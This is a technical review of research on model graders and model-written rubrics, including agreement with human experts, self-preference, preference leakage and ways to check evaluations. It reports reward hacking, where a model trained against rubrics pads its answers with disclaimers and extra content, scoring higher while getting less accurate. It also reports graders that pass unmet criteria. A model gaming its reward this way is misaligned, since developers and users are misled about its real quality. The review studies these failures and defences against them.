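On SummEval, rewriting the contested criteria made the graders agree more, but rewriting other criteria did not. The graders' disagreement was therefore a sign that they read the contested criteria differently. But the rewriting did not bring their combined marks closer to the experts' marks. On the other two datasets, no gain in agreement met the standard. The drop in agreement with physicians on HealthBench was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for nine comparisons.

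A likely explanation is that the rewriting settled on one reading of each criterion without information about which one the experts had used. Suppose some graders take "covers the important points" to mean every major fact in the article, while others take it to mean only the main event. A rewrite can make all of them look for every major fact. If the experts cared only about the main event, the graders would then agree on a standard the experts didn't use.

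The control rubrics weakly support the same conclusion. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly higher after rewriting the uncontested criteria than after rewriting the contested ones, but the interval for each difference included zero.

Two graders can agree and both be wrong, as happened in a trial run before the main test. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply does *not* ask the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply consisting entirely of questions should fail, but then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also passed the reply.

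The study has some limits. The researchers registered the plan in their own records, not with an outside registry. Three of the five graders and the model that did the rewriting were Claude models, which might have helped those graders interpret the new wording the same way. On HealthBench, the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the items, so a real effect could have been too diluted to detect.

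The SummEval result also doesn't rule out that the rewriting slightly improved agreement with experts, since the interval includes gains of up to about 0.02 on an initial correlation of about 0.50. A developer would probably not care about so small a gain, and the graders' agreement with one another didn't show how small it was.

CalibratedRubric raised agreement with human marks by removing contested criteria, but the remaining criteria were easier to grade. Both results support using disagreement to find weak criteria and then asking people what those criteria should mean.

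### Agreement with models and agreement with people

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared agreement between models, between models and people, and between people. The main test used 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, marked each answer. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of graders.

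| What they marked | Two models | A model and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

On the first two measures, the models agreed with one another about as well as people did. But a model agreed with a person only 58% as well as another person did on linguistic acceptability, and 66% as well on hallucinations. The models were consistent about something that people valued differently, so their agreement with one another did not show that they were as good as human graders.

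The models did much better on task quality, the factual part of the test, where graders could verify whether an answer met the task's requirements. Agreement between a model and a person was 88% as high as agreement between two people. Shared blind spots are therefore more serious for some kinds of judgment than for others. The paper classes hallucinations as a subjective measure, which is odd because whether an answer invents facts is a factual question. The people who graded hallucinations didn't agree much with each other either, perhaps because they would have had to look up the facts.

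Each correlation has to be between two individual graders, because an average of several people's marks is less noisy than one person's and so easier to match. On task quality, a model's correlation with the average of the three people was 0.52, and the correlation between two people was 0.47. Comparing these figures would make the models look better than human graders, but only because of the averaging.

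Mukherjee and colleagues also averaged the models' marks. On task quality, the average of two models came closer to the human marks than a single person did. On the other two measures, they estimate that no number of similar models would come as close as one person. The paper reports these results as angles, and converting them back to correlations makes the shortfall look modest. For hallucinations, one model's correlation with the average of two people was about 0.29, the average of five models reached 0.41, and a third person reached 0.44. Averaging therefore helped even though the models shared a bias. But this compares five models with only one person, and the average of five people would presumably have done better still.

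Agreement also depends on what the graders have been told to look for. When Song and colleagues had three leading models mark writing using rubrics that each model wrote for itself, the correlation between their marks was only about 0.24. When the models shared the names of five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still wrote their own criteria, it rose to about 0.62. The researchers conclude that shared structure accounts for 62% of the agreement, and that most reported agreement between graders is therefore an illusion.

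Agreement rises when graders share a rubric, but this doesn't show that their marks are shallow. Two teachers will disagree if one marks grammar and the other marks originality, and giving them the same headings makes their marks comparable. However, high agreement partly reflects the shared rubric, so it can't count as independent support for that rubric.

When the models had to write out what they knew about a subject before marking, they agreed with each other more on educational and academic writing but slightly less on literature. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that knowledge leads graders to shared standards where such standards exist. They had no human marks to compare against, so they can't say whether the grades became more accurate in either case.

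### Is model grading circular in principle?

All these studies treat the value of a model's verdict as something to measure. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that in many systems a model's verdict can't support an answer at all, however good the model is.

In their view, a claim is justified by observations and by rules of inference that someone has validated from outside. A new step adds justification only if it brings in a new observation or a new validated rule. A model that reads an answer and calls it correct only adds another claim of the same kind. They call it "semantic laundering" when such a claim is treated as an observation because it arrives through a trusted channel. For example, a software agent might ask a risk-assessment tool, which is just another language model, about a task and store the reply, "High risk", as it would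 store a database record.

Romanchuk and Bondar's formal result assumes that the system treats the agent's claims and the tools' outputs as interchangeable, accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation, and lets claims written by models affect which claims it accepts. The system can therefore end up using models' claims to justify models' claims. They conclude that model grading is "structurally unsound" under these conditions, and that a better model would not fix the problem.

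In the ibuprofen example, one model produced the reference answer, rubric and grade, and no step brought in a fact about the kidneys. A second model's approval should not count as much as a laboratory result.

Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that their argument applies only where its assumptions hold. They let a system count two kinds of tool output as observations: reports about the outside world, such as a database record, and calculations based on such reports. Using an official exam key or running a program to see whether it gives the right result can prevent circular agreement, because both bring in information from outside the models.

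An outside source has to supply the standard for a correct answer, not just the means of checking against it. If a model misunderstands a programming task and then writes the tests for it, its program may pass every test when a computer runs them, because the expected results came from the same misunderstanding.

The step from a lack of independence to a lack of reliability is a weaker part of the argument. A grader's verdict is evidence if the grader is more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one, whether or not it shares training data with the answerer. GPT-5 is about as far from independent as a grader can be when it grades its own programs, and it was badly biased, wrongly passing 38% of the tests those programs had failed, but it caught the other 62%. If its grading carried no information, it would have passed failures as often as successes.

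Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that a language model's judgment is not a validated rule, since their definition excludes text that a model generates partly at random, but that would settle the question only by definition. Laboratory tests for infections are sometimes wrong too, and doctors treat them as evidence because researchers have measured how often that happens. A grader's judgments can become evidence in the same way. Suppose that 70% of answers are right and that a grader passes 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 91% of the answers it passes are right. If it passes 60% of the wrong ones instead, only 78% of the answers it passes are right, which is little better than the 70% the developer would expect without a grader.

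The reasoning becomes circular again if the developer tries to estimate those error rates from the models themselves. Gorbett and colleagues prove a version of this for their pairs of opposite claims. Without knowing which claims are true, one can only place the rate of shared error between two limits. The lower limit is the share of pairs in which both models contradict themselves, and the upper limit is the share in which both accept at least one of the same claims. For two consistent models that always agree, the limits are 0% and 100%.

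A developer can use a sample of blind expert marks to narrow that range and to correct the grader's scores. This works even if the grader isn't independent of the answerer, but the experts' marks must be independent of both.

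## Whether model-written rubrics reward model-like answers

A model that drafts a rubric may list what models tend to write, and model answers would then score above equally good human ones. Correcting the grader's errors wouldn't fix this, because the bias would be in the rubric.

Suppose a pharmacist suggests paracetamol to the patient with the sore back and tells them not to combine ibuprofen with lisinopril before speaking to a doctor, because the two together can strain the kidneys. A model gives the same advice, then adds some stretches, a list of warning signs and a reminder that it isn't a doctor. Experts might find the two replies equally useful. But a model-written rubric might give points for the stretches, warning signs and reminder, and the pharmacist's reply would get none of those points.

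### How to test the hypothesis

Two other explanations would produce the same scores. The grader may favour its own text, or model text in general, whatever rubric it applies. Or the models' answers may simply be better. To tell these apart, researchers would have to vary all three roles:

1. People and models answer the same questions.
2. Other people and models each write a rubric for every question, without seeing the answers.
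3. People and models grade every answer with both rubrics.
4. Experts who took no part in the other steps judge the overall quality of each answer without knowing who wrote it. The researchers then compare human and model answers that the experts rated equally good.

The table shows how many more points model answers would score than human answers if only one explanation were true and it were worth 10 points out of 100. The last column describes the answers before matching for quality. After matching, every value in that column would be 0.

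| Rubric writer | Grader | Rubric favours model-like content | Grader favours model text | Model answers are better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Person | Model | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Model | Person | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Model | Model | 10 | 10 | 10 |

More than one explanation may hold, so the most useful figure is the difference between two leads, with the same grader for both:

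rubric effect = model answers' lead with the model's rubric − model answers' lead with the person's rubric

If human graders score the model answers 14 points ahead using the model's rubric and 5 points ahead using the person's, the rubric effect is 9 points.

This calculation also helps when the matching is imperfect. Experts' ratings contain some random error, so if models write better answers on average, a human answer with the same rating as a model's is more likely to have been overrated. Both rubrics mark the same answers, so any remaining difference in quality adds to the models' lead under each rubric and largely cancels out.

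RubricBench varied the rubric writer and, on a small sample, the grader, but it did not compare human answers with model answers. A study of programming feedback varied the grader and the answerer but used a single rubric. Neither study varied all three roles, and neither did the studies of synthetic training data, Korean essays and climate questions that are also relevant to the hypothesis.

In Dhole and Agichtein's tests, physicians' answers scored low under model-written rubrics. This fits the hypothesis that such rubrics reward model-like answers, but the rubrics also deducted points for good behaviour, which would lower the score of any careful answer. To show that the rubrics favour model-like answers, models' answers would have to lose less than physicians' did.

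### Graders that favour model text

Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, collected feedback on 90 students' explanations of short pieces of Python code. Three teaching assistants and OpenAI's o1 commented on each explanation, which made 270 human messages and 90 from the model. Three of the researchers, who didn't know which messages came from o1, then marked them all against a rubric with five criteria, each worth up to 2 points. The rubric rewarded feedback that acknowledged what the student got right, identified a mistake, offered guidance, avoided giving away the answer and sounded conversational. The model also marked every message with the same rubric.

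The human graders gave o1's feedback an average of 8.50 out of 10 and the assistants' feedback 7.91, although two of the nine assistants outscored o1, one with 9.63. When o1 graded the feedback, it scored its own higher than the human graders had and the assistants' lower. The rubric was the same, so the wider gap must come from the change of grader.

A generally lenient or strict grader would have moved both averages in the same direction. However, o1 may have used more of the scale than the human graders did, which would raise the marks of the better feedback and lower those of the worse. Comparing only messages that the human graders had scored equally would test this. The study also can't show whether o1 favours only its own text or any model's text, because o1 graded no other model's feedback.

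People wrote this rubric, but model text influenced it. Chen and colleagues drew the criteria partly from research on teaching and partly from faults they noticed in models' feedback. They added the criterion on conversational tone because small models sometimes went off task or addressed the wrong person. Almost all the feedback in the study got full marks for tone, so that criterion barely distinguished o1 from the assistants.

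A grader can also favour text from a model trained on its output. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when one model generates training data for a "student" model and then grades the student's answers. Preference leakage occurs when the grader overrates the student because of features, such as style and format, that the student picked up from that data.

The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model, called a student, on each set of answers, then had the original models compare the students' answers. The preference leakage score is the percentage by which each grader's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two graders' win rates for that student. With Mistral 7B as the student, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. If their students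 were evenly matched, each would win about 62% of the comparisons judged by its own grader and about 38% of those judged by the other.

The effect weakened as the grader and the source of the training data became less closely related:

| Relation between the grader and the model that generated the data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data came from a model trained on the grader's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
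| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The graders could not reliably identify their own students' answers, so the bias probably did not depend on recognising them. In a later test with a newer Gemini model as a grader, another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning. This reduced the bias score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting had a similar effect. The bias was also weaker on mathematics questions than on subjective tasks such as writing.

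These results make the rubric hypothesis more plausible, because a model that favours certain features when grading may also include them in the criteria it writes. But Li and colleagues did not vary the rubric writer, and their score compares model graders only with one another, so a preference shared by all the graders would cancel out. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero, which could mean that neither favours its own student or that the two have similar preferences. The measure is therefore least able to detect a general preference for model text, which is the bias that matters most for human answerers.

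### Model-like traits in a rubric people helped write

Even when people help to write a rubric, it can favour traits that are common in model text. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, three undergraduates studying Korean language and literature scored six student essays and 24 model essays. The models' essays averaged 71.79 out of 100 and the students' averaged 53.44.

The models led the students by 4.72 points on spelling norms and 3.47 on using a suitably formal register, which together accounted for 44.7% of that gap. The models received the maximum mark for spelling every time, and for register 70 times out of 72. The students did better on creativity of content, with 4.44 points against 0.56 to 2.78 for the four models, and on natural Korean phrasing, with 3.89 against 2.22 to 3.06. They also tied for first on creativity of expression.

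The readers agreed much less on the criteria where students did well. For marks averaged over the three readers, the intraclass correlation was 0.82 for the total score but only 0.41 for creativity of content and 0.23 for natural phrasing. Developers often remove criteria that graders apply inconsistently, as CalibratedRubric does. Doing that here would have removed some of the students' best criteria and increased the models' lead.

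The weights also mattered, because the rubric gave 50 of its 100 points to expression, compared with 10 of 45 in the national framework that the readers adapted. This put more weight on areas such as spelling, where models rarely lose points.

None of this shows that the rubric was unfair, because correct spelling is a real merit in a school essay and the students' essays may have been worse. The gap fell from 24.75 points at elementary level to 8.63 at high-school level, as expected if older students write better, but each level had only two student essays. The readers were also not neutral, because they had seen which essays in an earlier set came from models before they helped write the rubric, and they guessed the source of each new essay as they marked it.

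The study shows that a large lead for model answers is weak evidence about who wrote the rubric. If a model had drafted these 16 criteria, the 18-point gap might have looked like proof that model-written rubrics favour models. Only a comparison with a human-written rubric for the same essays could show how much of the gap came from the rubric writer.

### Evidence that the models' answers are better

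*CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the simplest explanation for models' higher scores. It tested models on questions that users had asked a chatbot about climate change, such as how a particular set of climate simulations works. The comparison answers were "hybrids" that Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted and a person, usually a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher in the field, revised.

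Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for each question, using the hybrid answers, other model-written answers and people's preferences between them. A group of senior academics, mostly climate scientists, then edited the rubrics. They often found the drafts impressive, but noted that some left out important details or included no check on whether the question made sense.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the answers by comparing them in pairs. The pool of experts and the senior scientists did the same. The table gives the results as Elo scores, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Only differences within a column are meaningful.

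| Answerer | Gemini 2.5 Pro as grader | Experts | Senior scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1135 | 1115 | 1149 |
| GPT-5 | 1150 | 906 | 1040 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1018 | 950 | 959 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 969 | 1015 | 943 |
| Hybrid | 945 | 1015 | 910 |

Claude scores well above the hybrids in all three columns, so its lead is unlikely to come only from a model grader's preferences. The results for GPT-5 are much less clear, because the model grader ranked it first and the experts ranked it last. Huebscher and colleagues suggest that the experts had become used to Gemini's style, and note that the senior scientists agreed with the model grader. But those scientists had edited the rubrics that the grader used, so their agreement with it is not fully independent. They also judged only 72 comparisons, chosen from cases where the experts and the grader disagreed, and the margins of error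 exceed 100 points.

The experts' ratings of separate qualities are more informative. The hybrids came last for knowledge, scoring 831 against 970 to 1078 for the models, but were far ahead for images. This supports the view that the models' answers contained more knowledge, at least compared with those of people editing a weaker model's draft, but it doesn't show how the models would compare with an expert writing alone.

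The researchers also had Gemini grade again without the question-specific rubrics. The hybrids lost ground, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 overtook them. If the rubrics had favoured model-like content, the hybrids should have gained ground when they were removed. The rubrics had apparently helped the hybrids, probably because Gemini had drafted the criteria from those answers.

This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis. A rubric may favour answers like the ones its writer saw, whoever wrote them. The test is not decisive, because the hybrids began as Gemini drafts and so were partly model-like. A cleaner test would give the same rubric writer human answers for half the questions and model answers for the rest, then check which kind of new answer gained in score.

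When grading with the rubric, Gemini also often gave high marks to claims that matched the criteria but had no supporting reference. It followed the general instruction to disregard unsupported claims more strictly when it graded without the rubric. This matters because some models made up many of their sources, including about a quarter of the links in o3's answers.

### What training against a rubric reveals

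Training can make a rubric's preferences much easier to see, because a small reward for extra content can gradually change everything the model writes. Raising the score without improving the work is known as reward hacking.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, separates two causes of this problem. The grader may give credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, a model-generated collection. One grader supplied the rewards, and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the answers.

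The researchers measured grader error by taking the criteria that the model had begun to get credit for since the last check and calculating the share, weighted by points, that all three panel members rejected. When GPT-4o mini supplied the rewards on medical questions, the share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

Both graders made similar mistakes. They passed criteria with several parts when the answer met only some of the parts, treated implied content as stated, and accepted points related to the criterion but different from it. For example, a grader might pass "warns that ibuprofen can strain the kidneys and weaken the effect of lisinopril" when the answer mentions only the kidneys.

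A better grader did not solve the problem of gaps in the rubric. On 500 medical questions, the panel compared the original model with the one trained using GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged the answers without them.

The trained model wrote much longer answers, averaging 5,778 characters instead of 2,086. It met 42.5% of the criteria that reward including certain content, up from 27.6%. Safety disclaimers showed the largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%. But the model did slightly worse on criteria that require a claim to be true or certain content to be absent. The rubrics had encouraged the kind of padding the model added in the ibuprofen example.

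The table shows how the panel's ratings, given without a rubric on a scale from 1 to 7, changed after training. The last column is for HealthBench questions, which were not part of the training.

| Quality | RubricHub questions | HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
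| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The graders without rubrics were models too, and their instructions may have pushed them towards this result. They were told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They also had to base the mark for factual correctness on the number of errors, so a longer answer would score lower even if the same share of its claims were wrong. As training went on, answers that met more of the content criteria contained more wrong claims, but the share of claims that were wrong barely changed with the number of criteria met.

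The study did not have people compare the two models' answers. Medical experts had checked the panel's verdicts on single criteria, but that is weak evidence about its overall preferences. The results therefore show that the same models can reach opposite conclusions with and without a rubric, but not which conclusion a physician would share. The drop in conciseness is probably real, since the answers nearly tripled in length, though some patients might welcome the extra detail.

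HealthBench also allows an indirect comparison between model-written and human-written rubrics, because physicians wrote its criteria. When the panel, judging without a rubric, preferred the original model, RubricHub's criteria still favoured the trained model 86% of the time, compared with 58% for HealthBench's, excluding ties. This fits the idea that model-written rubrics give more credit for added content. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to truth and the absence of faults, compared with 8.6% in the RubricHub sample.

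But the questions were different, and the model had trained on RubricHub's rubrics, so it had practised meeting similar criteria. A better test would be to train one model on physicians' rubrics and another on model-written rubrics for the same questions. Even the physicians' rubrics favoured longer answers that the panel otherwise liked less, so having people write the criteria would probably reduce the problem but not remove it.

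### Rubric Dropout

One remedy is to make the rubric harder to exploit by changing which criteria count. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, describe a method that ignores a random subset of the criteria at each training step:

reward = points for the kept criteria that the answer meets / total points for the kept criteria

Suppose the ibuprofen rubric gives 5 points for the kidney warning, 3 for suggesting a pharmacist, 2 for clear headings and 2 for a disclaimer. An answer with only headings and a disclaimer normally scores 4/12, or 0.33. If a step drops either the headings or the disclaimer criterion, the answer scores 2/10, or 0.20. If a step drops the pharmacist criterion instead, it scores 4/9, or 0.44. The reward for the same answer therefore varies between steps. At each step, all the answers to a question are graded on the same subset of criteria, so their scores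 remain comparable.

The method also makes rewards noisier for answers that rely on a single criterion. Suppose two answers each beat the average for their question by 6 points. One gets its whole lead from one criterion, while the other gets 2 points from each of three. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 3 points, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first and about 1.7 for the second. Noise slows learning, so the model should be slower to learn tricks that satisfy only one criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established cause of their results.

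GPT-4o mini supplied the rewards for training Qwen3 models on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the models' answers to questions from HealthBench and ResearchQA, using those benchmarks' own rubrics. In ordinary training, the scores Claude gave rose for a while and then fell, even as GPT-4o mini's scores kept rising. The table shows the scores Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter model.

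| | HealthBench, peak | HealthBench, late in training | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Dropping about half the criteria | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout helped mostly by slowing the decline. Peak scores were nearly the same with and without it, and on ResearchQA the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 in ordinary training. A developer who stopped ordinary training at its peak would have got a better model than one who used dropout and kept going. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the training grader's score doesn't show the decline.

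*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a signal that could help with this. The developer shows the model the rubric, has it write answers, and measures how much less likely the model would be to write them without seeing the rubric. This calculation needs no outside grader. The difference should shrink as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In all four main training runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

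Dropping criteria individually works less well when several of them reward the same thing. If three criteria reward the same disclaimer and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested grouping criteria with similar wording and keeping or dropping each group as a whole, which improved the results further. But on medical questions, dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none.

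Dropout can't add a missing criterion. If no criterion in the rubric mentions the kidneys, no subset of the criteria will either. Dropout also doesn't change what the rubric rewards on average, so a rubric that gives most of its points for added content will still favour longer answers.

### RubricArmor

Another approach is to repair the rubric before training starts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, present a system called RubricArmor that searches for bad answers the rubric would pass:

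1. A model drafts a rubric from the question.
2. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
3. A grader checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge of quality confirms the defect.
4. A repair model revises the criteria to catch the defect.
5. The grader checks that the bad answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision hasn't damaged the other criteria.
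6. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three in a row bring no accepted change.

In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The revised rubric also checks the location.

Rubricon also uses deliberately bad answers to find gaps in rubrics. RubricArmor goes further, changing a rubric only when a bad answer passes the current one. In tests on nine sets of paired answers, its rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one go.

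Accuracy was higher when the attacker tried to write a bad answer that met the rubric than when it only described possible defects (71.7%) or wrote answers that met the rubric without trying to include a defect (72.8%). The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. On JudgeBench, accuracy rose by 11.5 points with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but by less than a point with GLM-5.1, which already did well without repairs.

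Training with the repaired rubrics also gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. After training on them, Qwen2.5 3B beat the benchmark's standard opponent 24.3% of the time, corrected for length, compared with 18.2% after training on rubrics written in one go and 15.6% before training. The correction makes it less likely that the model won by writing more. But GPT-4.1 did the grading, so the result could still reflect preferences that models share.

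RubricArmor's main weakness is that a model confirms the defects. In the main tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite drafted the rubric, wrote the bad answers, judged their quality and made the repairs. If it failed to account for the fact that ibuprofen can strain the kidneys, it would not confirm a defect in a reply that mentions only the stomach, and the rubric would stay unchanged. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can carry over into the rubric. A pharmacist could confirm the defects instead, without having to write any criteria.

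RubricArmor also looks only for bad answers that score well. If model-written rubrics do favour model-like content, they will also give low scores to good answers, such as the pharmacist's short reply. A developer could search for those by collecting answers that experts rate highly, picking out those with low rubric scores, and checking whether each missing point matters to the patient.

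## Checking a model-graded evaluation against independent evidence

The answer, rubric and grade can all look sound and still share a mistake, so a developer needs evidence from outside the models. The procedure has five steps:

1. Record which model or person filled each role.
2. Have the grader mark answers whose quality is already known.
3. Have experts write their own rubrics and mark a sample of answers blind.
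4. Swap the rubric writer and the grader, and see whether the ranking changes.
5. Report results by model family and type of criterion, and correct pass rates for the grader's errors.

### Recording the roles

A record of which models built, graded and answered a benchmark can show where circular agreement could arise. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, report that two Gemini 2.5 models helped build BusinessCaseBench, a benchmark of 615 questions drawn from 238 business-school cases. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also graded the answers, and Gemini 3 Flash was one of the three main models tested. Using Gemini models to build and grade the benchmark could have favoured Gemini 3 Flash, but it scored lowest of the three, with 81.6% against 88.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 87.2% for GPT-5.4.

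The record should also include dates, because a model's output can change even at settings meant to remove randomness. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes one test case in which nine of ten runs agreed, but three runs six days later all gave the opposite answer.

### Answers of known quality

Blank sheets and official answers, which Lin used as anchors for ANY-TO-BENCH, reveal only a badly broken grader. A correct-looking answer with a planted error is a harder test. A pharmacist could take a good reply about ibuprofen and change "kidneys" to "liver", or delete the kidney warning. The deletion tests the rubric as well as the grader, because a reply that still gets full marks shows that no criterion covers the warning.

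*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) reports, for every rubric, the share of correct outputs that pass and the share of flawed outputs that fail. When most outputs are correct, overall accuracy can be high even if many of the flawed ones pass. The study's batches never contain two versions of the same output, so the grader can't find a planted error by comparing them.

When people check a model grader, the marks it gives matter more than its explanations, because an explanation can be right when the mark is wrong. In two of the examples in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how models mark students' mathematics, the grader named the student's key error and still gave too high a mark.

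Another test reverses a criterion, for example from "warns about the kidneys" to "does not warn about the kidneys", which should also reverse the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a different work from the MT-Bench study with a similar title, tried this with 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The verdict reversed for only 16.8% of answers written by a Gemma model and 32.2% of those by a Llama model. A grader that keeps its verdict is probably relying on its general impression of the answer.

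A small number of these tests proves little, since a grader that catches all of 30 planted errors could still miss up to about 10% of similar ones. The tests also cover only errors that someone thought to plant. If a model plants the errors, it will choose ones it can recognise, so experts or records of real mistakes are a better source.

### What disagreement can prove without any labels

Some faults, such as a verdict that changes with the order of the answers, show up even when nobody knows the right answer. Disagreement also reveals errors, because if two graders give different verdicts on the same item, at least one is wrong.

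*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to a whole set of items. The developer sets a standard, such as correctly grading at least 70% of the items that deserve each verdict, and checks whether both graders could meet it under any possible answer key. If they couldn't, at least one grader falls short of the standard.

The paper's example uses 25 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4 and by the authors of that study:

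| | First answer better | Second answer better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Study authors | 4 | 18 | 3 |

GPT-4 chose the second answer 10 times, so it can meet the 70% standard only if the second answer is truly better in at most 14 pairs. By the same reasoning, the authors can meet it only if the first answer is truly better in at most 5 pairs and at most 4 pairs are ties. These limits add up to 23, but there are 25 pairs, so GPT-4 and the authors can't both meet the standard.

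Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm goes off even at a standard of 50%, but the published counts don't support this. If the authors' verdicts were the correct key, the authors would be right every time and GPT-4 would be right on 3 of 4, 10 of 18 and 3 of 3, more than half for each verdict.

The alarm doesn't show which grader is wrong or whether the items have a right answer. Corrada-Emmanuel also notes that it doesn't go off when all the graders accept the same mistaken answer key.

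### Staged blinding in BusinessCaseBench

BusinessCaseBench is a good model for collecting experts' views before the automated rubric and grade can influence them. Each question came with an instructor's solution, which the researchers' automated pipeline turned into a checklist of equally weighted criteria. Three people with training in grading business cases then checked the results in seven steps:

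1. They judged whether the question and the instructor's solution were usable.
2. They wrote their own rubric of at least three criteria, without seeing the model's answer.
3. They saw the answer for the first time and marked it with their own rubric.
4. They saw the automated rubric and rated it.
5. They saw the automated grade, with its reasons, and rated that.
6. They compared the two rubrics.
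7. They compared the two scores.

The order matters because people who have seen a model's criteria may stop looking for what those criteria leave out. The researchers report results for ten answers that all three people marked:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation between human and automated scores | 0.54 |
| Human and automated scores within 10 points of each other | 40% |
| Two humans' scores within 10 points of each other | 46.7% |
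| Average difference | Grader 6.4 points more lenient |
| Automated rubric acceptable or mainly acceptable | 100% |
| Automated grade acceptable or mainly acceptable | 96% |
| Automated score preferred or judged equivalent | 74% |

The first four results are the most useful because they use scores people gave while still blind. They suggest that the grader agreed with a person almost as often as another person did. But the 40% and 46.7% differ by only two comparisons out of 30. With so few comparisons, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.75.

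The last three results are weaker evidence because the annotators had seen the automated work, which might have persuaded them. "Mainly acceptable" is also a lenient standard. An annotator called only one grade unacceptable, and the three people's scores for that answer ranged from 0% to 100%.

Patel and colleagues conclude that the grading is "directionally aligned with expert judgment" and suitable for tracking relative progress. This conclusion is reasonable for large differences, such as the 23 points between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.4, but it doesn't establish the order of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were 1.2 points apart. If the grader was lenient by 6.4 points with both models, their order would stay the same, but ten answers are too few to establish whether it was equally lenient with both.

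The design also doesn't show why the scores differed, because the annotators graded with a human rubric and the model graded with an automated one. The annotators could mark the same answers again with the automated rubric to separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the grader. If their scores moved towards the model's, the rubrics were responsible for the difference.

### When the experts disagree

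Experts often disagree, and researchers commonly treat their median mark as the truth. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can make a model grader look better than a person.

The researchers reanalysed three sets of human marks from software engineering. One set covers 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes. Six people rated from 0 to 4 how well each message explained the reason for the change. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.75 between GPT-4's marks and the human median, and 0.69 among the six people. GPT-4 therefore seemed to agree with the raters better than they agreed with one another.

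The comparison is unfair because a median, like an average, is easier to match than one person's marks. He and colleagues instead hold out each person in turn and compare that person's marks with the median of the others. They do this separately for messages on which people agreed and disagreed:

| Messages | Share of messages | GPT-4 and the median | Six people with one another | Held-out person and the others' median |
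|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All six marks identical | 21% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Marks differ by one point | 29% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Marks differ by two points or more | 50% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

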